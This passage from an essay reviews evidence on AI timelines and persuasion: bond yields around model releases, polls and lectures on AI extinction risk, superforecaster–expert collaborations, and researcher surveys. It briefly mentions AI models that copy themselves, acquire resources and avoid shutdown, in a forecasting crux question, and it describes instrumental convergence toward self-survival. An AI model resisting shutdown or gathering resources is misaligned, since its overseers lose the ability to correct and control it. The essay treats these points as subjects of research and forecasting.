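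Other economists dispute the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth brings better goods rather than just more of the same, money may be more useful in the future than it is now. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for aging has a good reason to save for it.

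The economist Caleb Maresca has published one model in which AI could raise interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth because it will matter more once AI arrives, and their changing beliefs could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his later paper, in which AI automates most human labor, growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In that model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets grows from 6% to over 20%. A fast-growing economy can have very low interest rates if the people who buy safe bonds don't receive the gains. Maresca advises caution about inferring AI timelines from bond yields, and the conflicting results of his two models support that advice.

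### Bond yields when new models appear

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level, because researchers can match them to news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had already used the models.

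To test whether the fall could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random trading days in place of the release dates, keeping the number in each calendar year the same. After they corrected for the number of bonds they had examined, the fall was significant when the window was 15 trading days on either side of a release (*p* = 0.039), but not when it was 30 (*p* = 0.132).

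They then checked whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier (*p* = 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.040 for the longer one). In the shorter window, yields on 20-year bonds also tended to fall further when the forecast moved earlier by more (rank correlation 0.59). In the longer window, the correlation dropped to 0.17 and was no longer significant.

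This is the best sign so far that people handle their money differently when their timelines change. But yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues predicted that news of faster AI progress would raise them if investors reason as the Ramsey rule assumes.

Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall using a simple model in which one typical investor represents everyone. In this model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. The second explanation is hard to believe because the reductions add up to 2.9 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more in 2022, then steadily lower their estimate during three years of rapid progress.

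They also discuss three explanations that allow investors to expect faster growth:

- AI may shift wealth toward people who own risky assets, leaving the buyers of safe bonds poorer and more cautious, which is Maresca's later argument.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save a large share of their income and want somewhere safe to put it.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

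Their data cannot be used to determine which of these explanations is right. None of the three explains why yields did not rise around the releases that pushed the Metaculus date later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news, because forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, still moved toward faster AI progress.

The finding is also somewhat fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. One release date, in March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which moved bond markets for reasons unrelated to AI. Removing any single date leaves the results similar, but removing some combinations of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant. The share prices of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, and of large US companies in general mostly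 moved as they did around random dates.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reproduced the fall in yields and then added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median open release. The total effect was hard to distinguish from zero when both kinds of release were included. Investors may expect different things from open and closed AI, as Björkegren suggests, or the pattern may be weaker than it first appeared.

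### Companies and households

Technology companies have acted on a much larger scale than bond traders. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the model, spending on this scale implies that the firms expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it.

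This spending is preparation to gain from a technology, and it is hard to dismiss as mere talk. But it may not show when companies expect AGI. A company can sell a data center's capacity to customers who want today's models, and it may keep building mainly because it fears that a competitor will. Each company's spending also helps bring the technology closer, so beliefs about the arrival date and the date itself influence each other, as they did with funding for assemblers.

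Households' savings and careers would be a more direct test of McCluskey's claim about ordinary people, but a survey would have to ask more than when people expect AI to arrive. Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that people who expect AI soon should save less, whether they expect riches or extinction. Maresca's 2025 model gives them a reason to save more, so that they own something when wages stop mattering. A clerk who expects to lose her job might also save more, or she might spend the money on retraining. If half of the people with short timelines saved more because of them and the other half saved less, a comparison of dates with savings would show no relationship, even though all of them had acted on their timelines.

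## Does exposure to arguments change people's minds?

McCluskey's remedy for inaction depends on the last step in his reasoning, that arguments can change people's beliefs about when a technology will arrive. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts had little effect on people's estimates of when automation would happen. But a forecast gives little more than a date and some experts' opinion, so a fuller argument might have more effect.

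Most researchers who have tested fuller arguments about AI asked people how dangerous it is, and only a few asked when it will arrive. A higher risk estimate doesn't show that someone's timeline has changed, because the estimate depends on both beliefs. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2100, and a 20% chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe before the century ends. Their estimate of the risk by 2100 is 12%. An argument that raises either the first number to 90% or the second to 30% would raise that estimate to 18%. If the question has no deadline, or asks people to assume that the technology exists, their timelines hardly affect the answer.

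### One short argument

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 AI Impacts poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. Because the estimates were conditional on the AI being developed, they measured perceived risk but not beliefs about when it would arrive.

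In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, the split is only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. If each of those 175 people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

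One of the eleven arguments was a sham. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from last at raising risk estimates but third for how compelling people found it, and AI Impacts thought it performed much like the others overall. The exact ranking is mostly luck, because each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer. But a study without a sham argument may overstate the effect of its arguments, because some people give a higher number the second time whatever they read in between.

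In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and estimates tended to fall instead, with 21 people lowering theirs, 7 raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in eighty, so this fall is better supported than the overall rise in the later round, when AI Impacts left out the counterarguments. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and 40 people is a small group, but the reversal suggests that arguments for concern that persuade people on their own may lose their effect when counterarguments are included. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would show whether people respond to the content of the objections or only to learning that objections exist.

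The argument from expert opinion, which advocates use constantly, did worst. The same reader had a plausible explanation. The argument was that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, and its example was 5%, which gives someone who has just answered 24% a reason to lower their estimate. Citing experts on timelines could backfire in the same way. An American who expects AGI in two years has a reason to relax after hearing the much later dates that AI researchers give.

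Participants changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Their initial estimates were lower when they chose among buttons, two of which read "less than 1%" and "1–5%". Some answers made little sense. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors, so the 1.3-point figure is weak evidence.

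### A few pages for specialists

Specialists might respond better, since they can follow a technical argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after spending up to five minutes on a randomly assigned reading.

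Three of the four readings were warnings: a piece by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies; and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Afterward people seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant. The readings had similar effects despite differing greatly in tone and content.

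Only 87 people continued past the reading. If they were spread evenly, each text had about 22 readers. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on Field's five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but the experiment could still have missed a modest effect.

Field's survey comes closer to timelines than the poll, because one of the nine statements was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Before the reading, 42% agreed. Academics averaged 3.18 out of 5 and AI safety researchers 1.86. This is nearly McCluskey's account of complacency in the form of a survey item, and two in five specialists endorsed it. Unfortunately the statement combines a belief about the date with a judgment about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years could agree or disagree with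 it, and a person could come to disagree with it without moving the date at all. (Field also asked when people thought AGI should be built, but the answer to that is a wish, not a forecast.)

McCluskey advises talking about Moore's Law, but in their written comments some participants were suspicious of arguments from trend lines. One compared the reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's Law until a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons, then declaring that human-level intelligence will follow. Another thought it unscientific to extrapolate from a graph at all. The general public may react differently.

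Field suspects that many specialists are skeptical because they don't know the safety literature. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives his explanation little support, because reading part of that literature for five minutes didn't noticeably change what people thought, though that may be far too short a time.

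### An hour with an advocate

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

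Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Respondents were not asked about dates, and the question set no deadline, so someone who expected superhuman AI in 2300 could answer 90% as readily as someone who expected it in 2030.

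The effect was largest among people who had heard little about the subject before:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) We would expect roughly this pattern if people respond to the content of arguments, because experts have already heard the arguments that are new to newcomers. The experts' decline comes from two people and could easily be chance.

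However, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk began the evening with about the same estimates as people who had heard a little. If each exposure raised people's estimates and the rise lasted, the first group should have started higher. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may eventually meet good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to spend an evening on this subject may also be unusually worried for newcomers already. The survey can't separate these explanations, but either of the first two would mean that the 12-point rise is temporary.

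The audience chose to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and their average starting estimate of 50.5% was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question. The rise in their estimates is therefore poor evidence of how the public would respond. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. If none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the mean rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

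Kestin and Soares also had no control group, such as a comparable audience at a lecture on another subject, so they cannot tell how much of the rise came from answering the same question twice in one evening. Social pressure may have added to it. The answers were anonymous, but the audience had just listened to Soares argue for a high number for an hour, and he obviously hoped their answers would rise. Soares and Kestin, who ran the conversation, both had an interest in the evening's success, so somebody else should repeat the experiment.

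People also became more confident in their estimates, and the increase was largest among those new to the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make people feel they understand a subject even if they don't.

Even so, the rise was several times larger than in AI Impacts' poll, although Kestin raised counterarguments throughout. Soares could reply to each one at Harvard, whereas the poll's printed counterarguments went unanswered. The audiences differed too much for a proper comparison, but the results fit the suggestion that an objection weakens an argument less when a reply follows it.

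### Eight weeks with the other side

Much longer exposure to arguments has changed people's minds less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters spent four months in discussion and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

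Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was enough for people new to the subject. McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had half forgotten that smart people might consider recent AI progress mostly hype, so he came unprepared to argue with them.

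The institute therefore ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Eleven "concerned" participants came mostly from AI safety research, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others connected to it. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

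Skeptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Only one mentioned learning something about the subject itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

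Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary spotted one notable gap. The skeptics' list left out the concerned group's first point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

### What would change their minds

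The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about a larger question. The institute wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and it turned the best of about 250 ideas into forecasting questions. For each, it asked participants how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about catastrophe by 2100 if the answer were yes.

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report works through a typical pair, a skeptic it calls Blake and a concerned person it calls Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the answer is "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If it is "no", Yael would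 come down to 19.4%. Weighting the two outcomes by how likely they are, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5. This reduction of about a twentieth comes mainly from concerned people becoming less worried if the answer is "no".

The median skeptic was more responsive than Blake and would move from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but thought a "yes" only 1% likely. Anyone with a very low estimate must expect small changes. Someone at 0.1% today can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to being at 1% later, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

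The answer to another question would probably drive the groups further apart. The question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, one of them Soares, would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. The concerned group thought the answer would be very informative. Seven of the nine skeptics who responded said it would not change their forecast at all. One explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they did not convince him now, he was not sure why he should follow them later. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely did not trust each other's analysis. This somewhat supports McCluskey's rival explanation for inaction, that people's stated views follow their allegiances. However, a person can also distrust an analyst after examining the analysis carefully.

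### How fast the world changes

The two sides nearly agreed on one timeline question, which was how likely "powerful AI" was to exist by 2100. The skeptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought.

Both groups were then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

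The skeptics had several reasons for expecting perhaps four centuries to pass between the invention and its full effect. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need robots to have power over the physical world, and that robots might lag far behind software. AI might run short of useful training data, and people might choose not to deploy it or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

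The same difference in pace appears in their forecasts of serious harm, defined broadly to include extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being:

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the columns do not add up exactly. The groups nearly agree over a thousand-year period, so much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about when it will become dangerous.

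The disagreement stemmed from different starting assumptions. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden upheaval is unlikely unless someone shows otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics tend to see the world as resilient. The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans appeared. Both starting points are reasonable. Assuming that little will change works very well for most questions, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat that rule. But it will always miss the rare large changes, which are the only ones at issue here. The concerned group's comparison rests on a single species and on events very unlike software development.

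The skeptics' assumption resembles the default timeline that McCluskey described. These superforecasters still held it after spending 80 hours on the question, so they, at least, were not using a remote date as an excuse to avoid the subject.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting. The skeptics had a good reason, because if a catastrophe requires six independent things to happen and each is 70% likely, the chance of all six is only 12%, although every step sounds probable. The concerned group applied the same arithmetic to survival, which would also have a 12% chance if it required six such things to go right. The dispute is therefore over which outcome needs the long list of conditions, and people who assume that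 the world normally carries on as before will think it is catastrophe.

The skeptics mostly found the theoretical case unpersuasive but expected to become more worried if real systems showed dangerous abilities. METR (2025) has since tried a similar approach in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how particular test results would change their forecasts of AI progress and its effects.

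### From risk to timelines

None of these studies shows whether arguments change people's timelines. AI Impacts and Kestin and Soares did not ask about dates, and Field had one statement that touches on them. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask, but in a survey that a participant suggested once the project was under way. The groups had already begun to talk when they gave their answers of 2045 and 2450, and there are no earlier answers to compare these with.

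The results on risk are not a reliable guide to whether arguments change people's beliefs about timelines. The two groups in the collaboration agreed closely on when powerful AI would exist, but their estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold, so one belief can evidently change a lot without the other. The concerned group also gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 2%. But when participants imagined that such growth had happened, ten thought it would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some of them reasoned that only well-controlled AI could make the world that rich. An argument that brought these people's timelines forward could therefore have raised or lowered their estimates of the risk.

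Beliefs about timelines may be easier to change than risk estimates in that a claim about the next three years of AI progress can be checked in three years, whereas nobody can check a probability of extinction. They may be harder to change in that people have heard many failed forecasts and some specialists distrust extrapolation on principle. I expect the Harvard pattern, in which newcomers change their minds most, to hold for dates as well, because newcomers have the most to learn. The size of the effect is unknown.

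How long any change lasts is equally uncertain. AI Impacts, Field, and Kestin and Soares all presented the argument and asked their second question in the same sitting, which Field lists among his study's limitations. McCluskey's chain requires a change that lasts for months or years, long enough for someone to finish a book or choose a different career.

### Stubborn people or weak arguments?

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the collaboration reflected badly on the concerned group's arguments. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to bring smart people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, because it makes their work enormously important,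 while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. He was replying to a commenter who had suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the historical record can't contain an example. He agreed that this probably explained the group's reliance on theory, but didn't think it made their arguments more reliable.

The critic's case has weakened since, because he relied on the superforecasters' record, which has turned out to be poor on AI. For example, their median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years too late. This doesn't show that the concerned group's estimates of catastrophe are right, since those are about a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute is waiting for its 2030 questions to resolve to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years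 hold different views about long-term risk. But superforecasters' refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence against an argument about AI than it seemed in 2023.

Both the skeptics and the concerned participants were willing to change their forecasts in response to events, but they gave little weight to each other's reasoning. The median skeptic named a result that would make them ten times as worried, and several concerned participants lowered their forecasts when governments began to react.

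The choice of participants explains some of this. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already sat through months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, so the arguments had probably already changed their minds as much as they could. The Harvard audience was biased the other way, because it consisted of people willing to give up an evening to hear an alarming case. Ordinary people who come across an argument about AI are less resistant than the skeptics and less receptive than the Harvard audience. AI Impacts' poll was the only one of these studies to survey such people, and it found an effect barely distinguishable from noise.

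I think the arguments were weak because they relied on a series of steps that nobody could yet check. A listener who distrusts such reasoning can reject the conclusion without finding the faulty step. One of McCluskey's suggestions, that advocates explain realistic pathways from present tools to an assembler, has the same weakness, because in 1999 they had no working machine to show.

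## What changes timelines when arguments do not?

AI researchers expect human-level AI about two decades sooner than they did in 2016, and nearly all of that change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People had been publishing arguments for short timelines for years before that, so the obvious difference was that anyone could now try the program themselves.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

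AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) required respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

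The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the four dates, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents:

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
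| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Timelines shorten partly because time passes. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed since the earlier survey. The forecast date was only two years earlier, or about one year earlier in AI Impacts' later account. It then moved earlier by twelve years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and by another five in the fourteen months after that.

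Different people answered each time, so part of the jump could reflect who took part. AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. But it used six again in 2024, and the forecast date still moved earlier.

The effect of ChatGPT is harder to separate from that of the public debate that followed, since prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI in 2023. The surveyed researchers' other answers suggest that seeing the systems mattered. They also predicted earlier dates for many narrower achievements, and their expected wait for AI that could write a best-selling novel fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. Using a chatbot might give someone a reason to expect AI to write better novels, but warnings about superintelligence would not.

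The wording of the question still affects forecasts more than anything that has happened since 2016. The forecast date for automating every occupation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is still 56 years later than the date for automating every task, which has moved by only 19 years since 2016.

Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey invitation went to 19,874 addresses and got replies from only about 10% of them. It also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These researchers see new models before anyone else, so the survey may lag behind opinion inside the companies.

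Researchers' forecasts moved earlier, but they still disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In the latest survey, 34% wanted faster development over the next five years, 34% wanted slower development, and 29% preferred the current pace. The share who wanted "much slower" development rose from 5% to 9%. There was more agreement on safety, with 72% wanting more research on it.

### The expert panel in spring 2026

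The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition is demanding because AGI has not arrived if the system falls short in even one of these occupations.

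The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast has a quarter of its probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

These dates leave out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. With that included, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions. A newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence.

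Forecasters answering the question must also predict what panelists will say. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that other panelists will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism over an earlier question of this type. Experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would judge AI progress by 2030 to be closest to a "rapid" scenario, and the institute had reported the figure as the probability of that scenario. But if every expert were sure that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute corrected its report.

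There are no earlier answers to compare with the panel's AGI date, but the panel did come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

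About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier rating on the ten-point scale, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, during nine months of rapid progress. Progress may be visible mainly to people who already follow the technology, in which case it would not change the views of McCluskey's uninterested newcomer.

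### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Well-known individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their AGI dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The combined forecast on Metaculus also moved later that year. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others moved their dates earlier again, and hardly anyone who published a revision in those months moved to a later date.

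A forecast can move one way and then back as news arrives without either move being a mistake. But a sound forecaster should be unable to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035, but expects to say 50% once the next models come out, should say 50% today.

A probability that moves back and forth too much can be a sign that the forecaster is overreacting. If *p* is the probability of an event by a fixed date, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain the forecaster is. For a sound forecaster, the squared changes in *p* add up, on average, to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose someone goes from 40% to 60% and back, twice. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.04, or 0.16, but *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 both before and after, so the fall is zero. One such record could be bad luck, but the same record from most forecasters would mean that they overreact. This test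 needs a series of probabilities for one fixed date, which forecasters who publish a median year and a range don't supply.

Kokotajlo's reasoning in 2026 is an example of how a forecaster revises a timeline. He wanted to know when AI would make programming about 20 times faster, the point at which he thought an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He put the current speed-up at twofold. The speed added by AI therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without it, which takes 4.25 doublings.

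Anthropic's staff estimated that their speed-up had gone from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. That implies that the gain over normal speed doubled every two months, which would put the 20-fold speed-up less than nine months away. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the company's newest model was above its long-term trend, which gives 15 months. He then settled on a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower, and published a forecast of 21 months. The second adjustment lengthened the forecast about as much as the first, and without either the forecast would have been less than half as long.

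Forecasters follow the same benchmarks and read one another's posts, so when ten of them move their dates earlier in the same spring, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. People who saw no reason to change their dates also had less reason to publish anything. The 2026 revisions look like reasonable responses to faster progress. The case for the 2025 move toward later AGI dates is weaker, because the combined forecast for that year's benchmarks turned out about right and so gave little reason for it.

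### Smoke in a waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how other people affect someone's response to danger. Male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a wall vent. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for someone to report it.

| Who was in the room | Rooms in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|
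| One student alone | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| One student with two helpers of the experimenters, who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 (10%) |

If students in rooms of three had each behaved as they would alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of those rooms. The samples were small, but a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

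Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the result to AI in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In a passage reproduced in *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for going. He argued that no event will give people the same assurance about AGI, and that even as the evidence accumulates, respectable people will be able to say at every stage that AGI is decades away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people can act anyway or wait "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

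Yudkowsky attributed inaction to fear of embarrassment more than to doubt about the fire. Latané and Darley's interviews with the students point at least partly the other way. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was harmless steam or vapor from the air conditioning. They may have made this up afterward as an excuse. But if they meant it, their companions' calm had changed what they believed, and an alarm that only gave them permission to leave would not have corrected that belief. For AI, the first explanation implies that many people privately hold short timelines and keep quiet, and the second that they hold long ones because everyone around them seems relaxed.

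He also claimed in his essay that, historically, major technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Both could be right, since a technology might seem decades away both when it is 5 years off and when it is 50 years off. In that case, how far away it seems would not help predict when it will arrive.

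Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that people often act on accumulating evidence without waiting for an alarm. In her organization's surveys, for example, researchers brought their median date forward by 19 years with no agreed signal that it was now respectable to do so. But survey answers carry little risk of embarrassment, so they are better evidence of what people privately believe than of what they will say to colleagues.

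The release of ChatGPT complicates the argument for both sides. Anyone who used it knew that millions of others had too, and that shared knowledge is much of what makes a fire alarm work. The largest change in surveyed timelines followed its release, yet researchers still put human-level AI 24 years away in October 2023 and 18 years away at the end of 2024.

### September 2026

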